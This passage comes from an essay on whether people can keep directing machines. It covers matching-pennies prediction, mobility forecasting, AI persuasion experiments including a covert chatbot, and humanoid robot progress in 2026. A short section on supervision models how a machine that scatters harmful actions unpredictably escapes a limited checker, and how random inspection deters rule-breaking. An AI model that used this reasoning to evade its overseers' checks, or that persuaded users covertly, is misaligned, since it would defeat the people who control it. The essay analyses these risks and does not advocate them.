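This kind of complexity depends partly on the observer. Someone who saw only the replies of Turing's small program on the Manchester computer could not predict the next one, but someone who had its instructions could. If people are unpredictable mainly because they are complicated, machines with more data and better models will predict them better. Randomness would protect people from prediction for longer, but people are bad at behaving randomly.

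### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a penny at the same moment. One of them, the predictor, keeps both coins if the sides match. The other player keeps them if they differ. Suppose the player shows heads with probability *p* in every round, regardless of what happened before, and the predictor guesses heads with probability *q*. The predictor then wins with probability

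*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

A player who shows heads 60% of the time loses 60% of rounds to a predictor who always guesses heads. After 100 rounds she is 20 pennies down on average. If she shows heads with probability one half in each round, the predictor's chance of winning is also one half, whatever the guess, so even a clever predictor gains nothing on average. She needs neither cunning nor irrationality to do this, because she can toss the penny.

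A player who shows heads half the time can still be predicted if the rounds follow a pattern. *Challenging local realism with human choices* (Abellán, Acín and colleagues, 2018) describes the BIG Bell Test, a set of physics experiments that needed unpredictable human choices. About 100,000 people entered 97,347,490 zeros and ones in an online game, in which a learning program tried to guess each choice and players scored better when it guessed wrong. They chose zero 52.4% of the time, which is close to even, but they switched digits 64% of the time. The table shows how often two very simple predictors would win.

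| Player | Always guess heads (or nought) | Always guess a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Heads 60% of the time, each round independent | 60% | 48% |
| Tossed coin | 50% | 50% |
| BIG Bell Test players, taken together | 52% | 64% |

People switch too often because they expect even a short random sequence to look well mixed. The psychologist Louis Goodfellow noticed this in the 1930s while working on a radio show that claimed to test telepathy. In Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014), the science writer William Poundstone says 78% of Goodfellow's subjects began an imaginary series of five coin tosses with heads. Listeners to the show picked the equivalent of heads, heads, tails, heads, tails nearly 30 times as often as five tails in a row. A real coin produces each sequence once in 32 tries on average.

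### The Bell Labs machines

Bell Labs researchers David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon built machines in the early 1950s to exploit such habits. Hagelbarger had a practical reason, suggesting in his paper about his machine, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, that telephone companies might want computers that could adjust to customers' changing needs.

Hagelbarger's machine tracked three facts: whether it had won the round before last, whether it had then repeated or changed its choice, and whether it had won the last round. That gives eight possible situations. For each one, a counter running from −3 to +3 recorded whether repeating or changing would have won recently. If the machine had won both of the last two times it was in a situation, it followed the counter. If it had won once, it followed the counter three times in four, and if it had lost both times, it chose at random.

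In *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2019) report that an AI won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds against people, or 53.3%. Chance alone would have given it about 4,898 wins. The surplus of 320 is more than six standard deviations, far too large to be luck. The advantage is still small, since people won nearly 47% of the rounds.

Shannon's machine used about half as many relays and tracked the opponent's habits. If the opponent had done the same thing the last two times a situation came up, the machine predicted that he would do it again. Otherwise it chose at random. In a 1953 memo quoted on LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, Shannon wrote that the machine was closer to Edgar Allan Poe's way of playing than to John von Neumann's. Poe had written about a player who reads his opponent's mind, while in von Neumann's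 game theory the safe strategy is to play each side half the time.

Hagelbarger and Shannon had an umpire machine built so that their machines could play each other, and Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020), in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, rebuilt both in software and got almost the same result, 55.8 to 44.2 on average over ten games of 100 rounds. They also wrote a predictor that looked further back for repeated patterns. It beat both older designs by roughly 113 to 87 over 200 rounds, so a longer memory was enough to find regularities that the relay machines had missed.

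Shannon was the only person Poundstone knew of who had beaten Shannon's machine. He ran its program in his head, worked out what it would guess and did the opposite. Tossing a coin would only have got him a draw. He won by understanding the machine, which is closer to effective control than to the irrationality Provine admired.

Trying to outguess the opponent seems to help less. A naive player expects the opponent to repeat its last choice, a slyer player expects the opponent to anticipate that, and so on. Tian and colleagues point out that these plans start to repeat after four steps because a coin has only two sides, so predicting a player never requires knowing how many layers of guessing the player has gone through. Their program kept revising its estimate of how each person moved between the plans, and it beat 27 of 30 volunteers.

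People may become less predictable when someone exploits their habits. In *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness*, Kim, Ohara and Kurokawa (2026) had nine people play one another in 108 matches of rock-paper-scissors, each 300 moves long. They scored each sequence of moves, giving higher scores to those with fewer repeated patterns. The highest score was 84 when people played a computer that chose at random, and a few sequences from matches between people exceeded that. When one player tended to punish the other's favourite recent move, the other's later moves tended to be more evenly spread, most clearly when they had been lopsided before. The study had nine players and no experimental manipulation, so this is suggestive at best, but it is the result here that most favours Provine. Kim and colleagues also note that people have long used dice, coins and cards for randomness, perhaps because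 they sensed that they could not produce it themselves.

### Predicting where people go and what they choose

People try to be unpredictable in a coin-guessing game, but they mostly don't in daily life. For *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2010) took three months of billing records for 50,000 mobile phone users and kept the 45,000 users whose records had the fewest gaps. Each time someone used a phone, the records showed the nearest phone mast, which located the person to an area of about three square kilometres. A typical user had no record for about 70% of hours, so the researchers had to estimate what a complete record would have looked like.

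They measured each person's *entropy*, the average number of bits of new information gained by learning where the person is in the next hour. If a typical user had moved at random among the places he or she visited, the entropy would have been about 6 bits, the same as choosing among 2⁶ = 64 equally likely places. When they accounted for the order of visits and the time spent at each place, it was 0.8 bits, the same as choosing among 2⁰·⁸ ≈ 1.74 places.

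A result called Fano's inequality turns entropy into a limit on prediction. If a person with entropy *S* moves among *N* places, the best possible success rate, *Π*, satisfies

*S* = *H*(*Π*) + (1 − *Π*) log₂(*N* − 1),

where *H*(*Π*) is the uncertainty about whether a guess will be right. With 64 places and *Π* = 0.93, the two terms are about 0.37 and 0.42, which add up to roughly 0.8. Song and colleagues found that the limit clustered near 93% across the whole group, even among people who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres.

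The 93% is a theoretical ceiling, not the accuracy of an actual forecasting method. A simple rule, guessing that a person was wherever they were most often found at that hour of the week, was right about 70% of the time. It was most accurate at night, at around 90%, and least accurate when people were going to lunch or heading home. Lu, Wetter and colleagues later tested actual forecasts on 500,000 people in Côte d'Ivoire in *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility*. They calculated a ceiling of 88%, and simple models based on past movements reached 87% for people whose patterns stayed stable.

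Such scores partly reflect how easy it is to predict that somebody will stay put. Cuttone, Lehmann and González (2018), in *Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility*, followed more than 400 people with more precise location data and found that a person's next place was much harder to predict than their location in the next time interval. Between 20% and 25% of moves were to places the person had not been before, and people visited about 70% of all their places only once. A forecast that chooses among a person's past locations will miss all of these first visits. Novelty therefore makes people considerably less predictable, although much of it may be as mundane as trying a different café.

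The broadest test so far is Centaur, a language model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta, on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Each experiment is written out in ordinary language, and the model learns to predict each choice from the text before it. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than existing models from cognitive psychology did, and it also predicted choices well when the tasks or cover stories changed.

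Centaur also left a lot unpredicted. In the version that *Nature* published in 2025, its average error on new participants, measured as negative log-likelihood, was 0.44, against 0.56 for the psychologists' models. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to what the person actually did, and the psychologists' models about 57%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes the idea that predicting choices this well makes the model a theory of the human mind. That matters less for control than for psychology, since Hagelbarger's machine exploited people without any theory of the mind. A more relevant limit is that participants mostly chose from options the experimenter had written down, so the experiments rarely tested whether Centaur could predict an action nobody had listed.

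### Why being hard to exploit does not put anyone in charge

These results refute the strong claim that machines cannot anticipate people, though none shows that machines can anticipate everything. Even if Provine were right and every person could choose as randomly as a coin, this would only guarantee a player a draw on average in matching pennies. She would have no say over the stakes, the rules or when the game ended. She also could not take advantage of a foolish opponent, since she would win only half the rounds even against a machine that showed heads every time. *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* (Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia, 2015) describes the same asymmetry: randomising one's own moves can be easy, but recognising that an opponent's moves are not random can be arbitrarily hard.

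Directing others also requires being somewhat predictable. A dispatcher who sent delivery robots to random addresses would be impossible to predict, but she would not be running a delivery service.

Unpredictability can strengthen authority that someone already has. Tax inspectors choose some returns at random so that nobody knows which ones they will check. Suppose a clerk, or a machine, gains *g* by breaking a rule unnoticed and loses *L* if caught, and an inspector checks a fraction *f* of cases at random. Breaking the rule has a net gain on average only if (1 − *f*)*g* is greater than *fL*, or equivalently if *f* is less than *g*/(*g* + *L*). If the penalty is nine times the gain, random checks on just over 10% of cases are enough to deter rule-breaking. If the inspector can't impose any penalty, *L* is zero and breaking the rule is worthwhile unless the inspector checks everything. The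 power to penalise has to come from something other than unpredictability.

Machines can make random choices too. Both Bell Labs machines chose at random when their predictions failed, and Turing had proposed a random element for his learning machine in 1951. Unless people are better than machines at some other kind of unpredictability, it gives neither side an advantage.

### Whether people are more varied than models

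People do seem to give more varied answers than the language models of 2025. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 requests from real users that each had many good answers, and compared the responses of different models. In one example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, with settings that allow some randomness. Most of the 1,250 answers described time as a river or, less often, as a weaver. Individual models repeated themselves, and models from different companies gave very similar answers.

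That study mainly compared models with one another. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to both people and models, and found the models' answers much more alike than the people's. Random sampling evidently produced little novelty, since a model can vary its wording at random and still repeat the same idea.

This evidence favours the tool view. Organisations have a reason to keep people involved if they want ideas that their competitors' models won't also suggest. Models that respond alike are also easier for people to anticipate and plan around. But the sameness may not last, because it may come from how companies train their models, which they can change. People could also supply variety without being in charge, for example if a firm asked its staff for unusual suggestions and let a machine choose among them. Researchers on machine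 curiosity have worked since 1991 on whether machines can explore and produce new ideas of their own.

### Steering people without predicting them

A machine can persuade people without predicting what they will do, though Provine treats prediction as the main way it could get the better of them. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to charity. These results count against the idea that suspicion and cunning protect people against a machine's arguments, since debate champions have as much practice at verbal cunning as anybody. The donations show that AI changed what people did as well as what they told the researchers.

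Persuading people without their noticing seems to be much harder. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy, because the covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up, while the open one could argue about it throughout. Still, the result should reassure anyone who fears that everyday use of a slanted assistant quietly changes people's politics.

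Even a small effect can matter in a large group of unpredictable people. Suppose a million voters each decide by tossing a fair coin. The expected number of yes votes is 500,000, and chance typically shifts the result by about 500 either way. If persuasion raises each voter's probability of voting yes to 51%, the expected number rises by 10,000, or 20 times the usual chance variation. The persuader still can't predict any one person's vote but can be nearly certain that yes will win. In practice, a 1-point effect would reach only those who used the slanted chatbot and discussed the issue with it.

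People who change their minds after hearing a good argument are using their judgement, so being open to persuasion is not in itself a loss of control. Because the experimenters decided what the chatbots should argue for, the results don't support the own-goals view. They do bear on effective control, because a person may keep the formal authority to decide while a machine supplies the arguments that settle the decision. In Aghion and Tirole's model the boss knows when she is uninformed, but someone who has just heard a persuasive case may feel well informed and stop looking for other evidence.

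### When the machine is the unpredictable one

If unpredictability kept people in charge of machines, it should also help machines escape human direction. Provine came close to admitting this when he described Machiavellian robots, which he thought were still far off, as unpredictable. Carr, defending the tool view on Rough Type, avoids this difficulty by valuing machines for the opposite quality, a mindlessness that lets them calculate "without distraction or fatigue, doubt or emotion".

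Machines already surprised their designers when the penny-matching machines were new. Shannon (1953), in *Computers and Automata*, described a machine he and E. F. Moore had built to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. It represented the pieces as positive and negative electric charges and chose its move from a particular point in the resulting field. When it moved first, it won about 70% of its games against people. It often chose odd-looking moves that proved sound when the designers analysed them. Those surprises were welcome because a bad move could do no harm and there was time to study each move afterwards.

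A supervisor who has to catch bad moves before they take effect is in the position of the predictor in matching pennies. Suppose a machine takes 1,000 actions a day, ten of which are harmful, and the supervisor has time to check 100. If the harmful ones always come in the last 100 actions of the day, she can learn to look there and catch all ten. If they are scattered with no pattern she can detect, she will catch one on average, however much authority she has over the machine. The sameness that Jiang and colleagues criticized helps here, because faults that recur in the same form are easier to find. A company that made its models more inventive would give its supervisors more to check.

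## How far machines have taken over physical work (from 1961)

Most machines that do physical work are too predictable to give a supervisor this kind of trouble. In 1961 General Motors installed Unimate, the first industrial robot on a production line, at a plant in New Jersey. Unimate was a hydraulic arm that lifted hot metal parts out of a die-casting machine. Its movements were stored on a magnetic drum, and it repeated them all day.

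People expected much more automation to follow. John Diebold's 1952 book *Automation* was subtitled *The Advent of the Automatic Factory*, and in 1965 the economist Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, reported in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) that five million industrial robots were at work in 2025, 9% more than the year before. But the IFR also puts the world average at 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about 66 people for every robot.

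Most of those robots work much as Unimate did. Rivière and Denain (2026) note in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, that the large majority follow a script or are remotely controlled by a human operator. An arm in a car plant may weld the same joint thousands of times, and it is clearly under human direction because an engineer settled every movement in advance. Who directs a robot is less obvious when it looks at its surroundings and chooses what to do next, but robots like that have been much harder to build.

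### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now use the name Moravec's paradox for the observation that things people do effortlessly, such as seeing and grasping, are hard for machines, while much of what people find hard is easy for machines.

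Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for a very long time, and natural selection has made the human brain so good at both that people don't notice the work involved. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. Moravec called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and suspected it seems difficult only because people have not yet mastered it.

The demands of the tasks explain part of the pattern without reference to evolution. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Handling objects also involves contact forces, and what robots learn in simulation about moving around transfers to the real world more reliably than what they learn about touching objects.

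The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has ever tested the paradox, and that it mostly reflects which tasks AI researchers find interesting. To see how this could happen, suppose 400 tasks are split evenly into four groups: easy for both people and machines, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for machines. Across all 400, knowing that a task is easy for people doesn't help predict whether it is easy for machines. But suppose researchers ignore the 100 tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright a picture is, and the 100 that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. In the remaining 200, every task that is easy for people is hard for machines.

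Narayanan also warns against treating robotics as permanently hard. Computer vision used to be a standard example of the paradox, until deep learning suddenly improved it in 2012 and 2013. He doubts the other half of the paradox, that reasoning is easy for machines. In his view, they reason well only in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete, and reasoning in open-ended fields such as law and science was still unsolved in January 2026.

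His point about selection means that nobody should use the paradox to forecast which job machines will learn next. It is a weaker objection to the paradox as a description of the present, because how people and machines divide the work depends on the tasks on which they differ. His doubts about reasoning look weaker after a year in which AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, although in mathematics, as in chess, anyone can check the result against the rules.

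### The races of 2026

Running falls between the two extremes because it takes balance and power but little handling of objects. In 2026, two-legged robots became faster than any human runner.

| Event | Robot | Robot's time | Human record | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-marathon, April | Lightning | 50:26 | 57:20 | 12% |
| 400 metres, August | Tiangong Ultra | 38.15 s | 43.03 s | 11% |
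| 100 metres, August | Tiangong Ultra | 8.64 s | 9.58 s | 10% |

Lightning, a robot built by the Chinese phone company Honor, won the Beijing E-Town half-marathon on 19 April. Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set the human record in Lisbon only a month earlier, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026). The robots' improvement since the previous year was more striking than their margin over Kiplimo. The Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) gives the previous year's winning time as 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, so the winning speed more than tripled in a year.

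The conditions were much easier than those of an ordinary road race. Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) describes a separate, rehearsed course, with support crews following the robots. Only 38% of the entries ran autonomously, and people steered the rest by remote control. Lightning also crashed into a barricade, fell, and stayed down until its handlers stood it up. A remotely controlled Honor robot finished ahead of Lightning, in 48:19, but Lightning took the title because it ran autonomously and the event used weighted scoring rules.

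The sprints took place at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026) reported the 400-metre result, and Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026) reported the 100-metre final on 26 August. Four days earlier, the best robot time over 100 metres had been 9.39 seconds. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026) counts 2,056 robots from 666 teams. It notes that the robots competed in their own categories and conditions, so the results do not replace any human record.

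The robot sprinters had trouble stopping. ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) reported that the day before the final, Tiangong Ultra finished in 8.86 seconds, hit the padded barrier at the finish and fell with sparks flying from its waist. After the final the robots collapsed one by one, and Xinhua's *Programmed to win, built to push the limits* (2026) adds that helpers carried some of them away on stretchers. Dennis Hong, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the speed a significant milestone but told the Associated Press that the fall raised harder questions, such as whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes.

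Hong's questions are directly relevant to effective control. A faster machine needs a faster supervisor or better brakes to stay as controllable as a slow one. At its average speed in the final, Tiangong Ultra would run 46 metres during the four-second delay in which the delivery robot travelled eight metres.

### Performance and competence

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told Scientific American that the half-marathon was "just a stupid publicity stunt". He argues that a single performance is good evidence of general competence in people but not in robots. If a person runs a half-marathon quickly, we can safely conclude that she has good balance, sees where she is going and could cope with a crowded pavement, because these abilities come together in people. A robot can have one of them without the others. Lightning's route was already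 in its memory, it did not deal with bystanders, and in Brooks's view it showed no safety at all. He would have been impressed by a robot that ran safely in a crowd, but he thinks engineers are nowhere near building one.

Jonathan Hurst, who co-founded the robot maker Agility Robotics, gives the race more credit. He helped build Cassie, a two-legged robot that ran five kilometres outdoors in 2021. He believes Cassie was the first two-legged robot to control its own running outdoors using reinforcement learning, and says perhaps six people in robotics noticed. Five years later, teams around the world were doing the same thing for a fraction of the cost. Hurst compares complaints about what the robots cannot do to complaints that the first cars did not fly, and sees the race as evidence that the field is now large enough to start on the hard problems.

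Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, thinks the achievement lies in the hardware. Motors could already power fast running over short distances, but they overheat in a long race. Honor solved this by pumping liquid around them. Ding concludes that hardware no longer limits robots and that researchers can concentrate on software. The fastest robots also have huge hip and knee motors, light shins and small arms, a design that suits racing but is poor for housework.

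Hurst and Ding disagree with Brooks about whether the race was worth holding, but all three would say that Lightning has nothing like a human runner's general competence. Hurst's own company has spent much of the past two years getting its robot to work safely in a warehouse, and Ding says people are wrong to think that running a record half-marathon is harder for a robot than folding laundry.

Alan Fern of Oregon State University, who worked on Cassie with Hurst, accepts that the robots without pilots were autonomous for this task, much as an early self-driving car was autonomous while it followed a lane. He suggests a better test, which is to put a robot somewhere it has never been and ask it to get through a crowded market without hitting anyone.

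### One workstation at a time

Robots look less capable at useful work than in the races. Rivière and Denain assessed 14 tasks in February 2026, choosing the best robot for each, whatever its shape. Robots were already in real use, at least as pilots, for all three navigation tasks: carrying people through buildings, delivering food and inspecting things underwater. Of the 11 tasks that involved handling objects, only picking and placing varied goods in warehouses had reached that stage.

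Robotic picking works in warehouses because a company can arrange the building around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that moves goods in and out of storage, is close to human speed and can handle a bag of sweets without crushing it. It works in an area without people and calls for a person when it can't manage an item. Other handling robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but they can make up for some of the difference by working longer. In a 20-hour day, a robot that is three times slower than a person does about 83% of the person's work in an eight-hour shift, while one that is ten times slower does 25%.

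Robots beat people at some individual factory workstations. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes the G2, a robot that taps holes in aluminium seat-belt parts. A worker took about 18 seconds per part, and the robot took as little as 12.9. If the robot kept up that pace, it would raise output from 200 parts an hour to 279. The parts are rigid and identical, so this is the kind of task where a robot is most likely to beat a person.

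The G2's maker also says that the robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error in an eight-hour trial at an electronics factory. Even if the figure is accurate, a robot that fails on average once in 760 tasks would have about a 5% chance of completing that many without an error. The trial is therefore good evidence that errors are rare, but not that they are rare enough for the robot to work unsupervised for a year.

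Fabric is harder because it stretches and slips. Aitu, a Chinese company that makes sewing robots, says its machines successfully separate pieces of fabric 97% of the time, which means about 30 failures in every 1,000 pieces. The 97% figure applies to a single type of product and fabric. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, compared the work to picking up tofu, which loses its shape if you grip it too hard and falls if you grip it too loosely. He said robots could perform individual processes well but could not yet run a whole production flow without people.

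Carmakers report similar limits. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports BMW's claim that a humanoid from the Californian company Figure moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly one every 50 seconds, during a ten-month pilot in South Carolina in 2025. In 2026 BMW was testing Figure's robots on another job at the same plant, moving components into trolleys, and one of its vice-presidents admitted that "they're still slower than humans". *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (Carscoops, 2026) quotes the remark and cites Ben Armstrong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who argues that simpler machines can do many of these repetitive jobs far more cheaply.

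### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Robots find it much harder to work in a home than in a factory because nobody arranges a home to suit them. Rivière and Denain identified the main obstacle as transfer, meaning the ability to use a skill on new objects and in new places without further training. Most demonstrations they reviewed showed a robot in a setting it had trained for.

In September 2026 Figure tested whether its robots could do housework in homes they had never entered. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had the robots tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed. By the company's own count, the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, as the Chinese technology site ifanr reported in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). An otherwise identical model that had not first learned from Figure's large collection of data on human behaviour had a success rate of 9%.

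*Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* (2026), from Tencent's technology news service, describes the strict rules Figure set. A robot got no credit for finishing part of a task, and a trial counted as a failure if a person stepped in even once for safety. To tidy the living room, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. Small weaknesses add up quickly under these rules. A robot with a 96% chance of putting away each of 14 toys would clear the room only 0.96¹⁴, or about 56%, of the time. So the robots may be better at the individual movements than the headline figure suggests, but someone who wants a tidy room would still have to check it every time.

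The robots had practised these three chores elsewhere, so the test showed that they could use known skills in unfamiliar rooms, but not that they could do a new chore. Even so, the rise from 9% to 56% is the best evidence so far that transfer improves with more data. It came only seven months after Rivière and Denain called transfer the bottleneck.

For now, companies use people to help robots with tasks the robots can't handle alone. The company 1X is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot called NEO, and Salvador notes that owners will be able to book a remote expert to supervise it through unfamiliar or complicated jobs.

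### How many robots are at work

Counts of humanoid robot shipments vary widely. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists two research firms' worldwide estimates of 19,100 and 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) describes another Chinese industry report that puts the Chinese figure above 40,000. The newest count is from Counterpoint Research, which also made the 22,000 estimate. It found that makers shipped more than 16,000 worldwide in the third quarter, bringing the 2026 total to over 38,000, according to the Chinese finance site Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

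Few of these robots do physical labour. In the first half of the year, entertainment, education, research and data collection took over 60% of shipments, guiding visitors and shoppers about 19%, manufacturing 13% and logistics 5%, according to Counterpoint figures reported by Yang (2026) in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. About 4,000 humanoids therefore went to factories and warehouses in six months. At the 2025 pace, factories install around 300,000 ordinary industrial robots in the same time. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops.

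The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) expects ordinary industrial robots to remain central to manufacturing. In May 2026 it predicted that humanoids would not become common as general helpers in factories or homes in the near or medium term. Its members sell ordinary industrial robots, so they have some commercial interest in that forecast, but it fits the evidence from BMW and from Figure's 30 homes.

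### Strength, planning and direction

The first step of the tool view, that machines will exceed people in strength, speed and physical skill, is therefore only partly true so far. Machines are stronger and faster than people, and they can work longer when they can plug in or swap batteries, although the best four-legged robots run for only about two hours on a charge. They are less dexterous than people, and the gap is widest with soft, varied or unfamiliar objects.

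Software has advanced faster at planning and analysis than robots have at handling objects, which is awkward for anyone who expects machines to do the labour while people do the thinking. Robot makers already use general-purpose language models for the thinking part of a chore, such as working out what needs doing, deciding where objects belong and tracking a plan. Rivière and Denain report that Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models for this purpose, and that Elon Musk expects Grok, his company's chatbot, to coordinate Tesla's humanoids. But the company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots succeeded only 75% of the time with harder laundry such as jeans. If that pattern continues, employers may find it cheaper to buy software for the planning and hire people for the physical work. Some firms already use software to direct human workers.

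An owner who lets a program plan how to tidy a living room has delegated the planning but is still in charge, as long as the owner chose the task and can call it off. But since programs can plan too, defenders of the tool view can't simply assume that planning is a human role and that people will therefore direct machines.

The robots now at work are under firm control, as defenders of the tool view can fairly point out, but much of that control comes from confinement. Vulcan works where there are no people, BMW put up extra barriers and partitions for its humanoid, and Lightning ran on its own course. A robot that can do only one job at one station cannot do much harm anywhere else. Better transfer of skills to new jobs and settings would make robots far more useful but remove this protection, so people would need another safeguard, such as reliable ways to interrupt a robot mid-task.

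Clothing factories could also come to depend on robots, as the hospitals did on the delivery fleet. Lou said that far more garment workers retire or leave the industry each year than robots replace, and that factories can't persuade people to stay. A factory that switched off its robots might therefore not find workers to replace them.

Strength alone does little to determine whether something stays under human direction. Horses are a better example of this than cranes, because a crane has no aims of its own, while a horse wants to eat grass and get away from whatever frightens it. Horses are also stronger and faster than their riders, yet people have directed them for thousands of years with reins, training, selective breeding and control of the food supply. So even a machine with goals that nobody gave it would not necessarily escape human direction. A horse's strength matters mainly when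 control fails, because a bolting horse does far more damage than a runaway dog.

A rider's great advantage over a horse is the ability to plan further ahead. If machines surpassed people only in strength and speed, they would be in the horse's position, and the tool view would be fairly safe. In *Erewhon*, Butler instead puts people in that position, and his argument rests on their growing dependence on machines. If machines also planned better than people, people would lose the advantage that has kept riders in control of much stronger animals.

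## Whether curiosity and exploration are beyond machines (from 1991)

If programs can plan a chore as well as people can, defenders of the tool view must explain what is left for people to do. The usual answer is that people decide what is worth doing, because they ask questions nobody set them. The World Economic Forum article that credited people with curiosity also claimed that machines can learn from the past but not imagine the future. On this view, a machine may search faster than a person, but a person has to be curious enough to start the search.

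Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, described what machines lacked in *Can Machines Ever Be As Smart As Three-Year-Olds?* (2015), an essay in the same Edge collection as Provine's. She granted that computers could find statistical patterns in enormous data sets and calculate how probable a hypothesis was, given the evidence. The really hard problem, she wrote, was "deciding which hypotheses, out of all the infinite possibilities, are worth testing". Preschoolers are good at this, sometimes better than adults, and nobody knew how they did it. In another essay, *Intelligent Machines*, she added that children are better than computers at going out and experimenting on the world, which developmental psychologists call "getting into everything".

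Gopnik did not say that machines would never be curious or explore. She thought computation was the only scientific explanation of how a brain can act intelligently, so children show that a physical system can be creative. She also drew no conclusion about who would be in charge. Openness to strange hypotheses does not put someone in charge, since three-year-olds have it and adults still run their households.

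The argument from curiosity also treats three separate abilities as one: exploring a problem, choosing which problem to work on, and caring about the answer. A detective can be good at following leads in an assigned case but bad at choosing which case to open, and could be good at both without caring whether the right person goes to prison. Evidence that machines can explore therefore doesn't show that they can choose a problem well or that they care about the answer.

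### Children in mazes

In *Exploring Exploration* (2020), Kosoy, Collins and colleagues, including Gopnik, proposed testing children and learning programs in the same virtual mazes. They gave children a controller with the same four movements a program would have. The children first explored a maze freely, then looked for a gummy sweet in a maze with the same layout.

| Children | Share of maze explored freely | Average steps to the sweet |
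|---|---|---|
| Low explorers | About 22% | 95 |
| Medium explorers | About 44% | 89 |
| High explorers | Up to 71% | 66 |

The most adventurous children needed about 30% fewer steps to reach the sweet than the least adventurous. This fits the idea that aimless exploration builds a mental map that is useful later, though children who were better with the controller might have both seen more of the maze and reached the sweet sooner. The children were also quite systematic. About 90% of their choices during free exploration, and 96% when they were looking for the sweet, matched a simple search rule: follow an unexplored path to its dead end, then go back to the last unexplored path.

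The paper contains less about machines, and its results were preliminary. Kosoy and colleagues predicted that learning programs would explore less efficiently than children, but they reported no runs of such programs in these mazes. They expected this because most such programs had to find something interesting by chance before their reward encouraged them to return to it. They also noted that programs learned over millions of steps, while psychologists usually measure children's learning over a handful of trials.

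Researchers have compared children and machines more directly with the blicket detector, a box that lights up when someone puts the right objects on it. Sometimes one object is enough and sometimes it takes two together, so the player has to discover what kind of rule applies as well as which objects matter. *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) found that children explored in many different ways, and that simple models choosing among a few known kinds of rule did not capture this variety well. Another paper from that year, *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, turned the task into a test for learning programs and language models.

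*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports a 2025 finding that language models given this task reliably identified rules that need only one object but failed on rules that need two together. Adults have a similar bias toward single-object rules, while young children explore with a more open mind. The finding supports what Gopnik said about children but does little to support the tool view, because the people who direct machines are adults.

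### Rewarding a program for learning

Engineers had been building curiosity into machines for more than two decades when Gopnik wrote her essay. They did it with *intrinsic reward*, a reward that a learning system generates for novelty or learning, apart from success at the assigned task. If *e* is the reward for the task and *i* is the intrinsic reward, the program learns to collect as much as it can of

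*r* = *e* + *i*.

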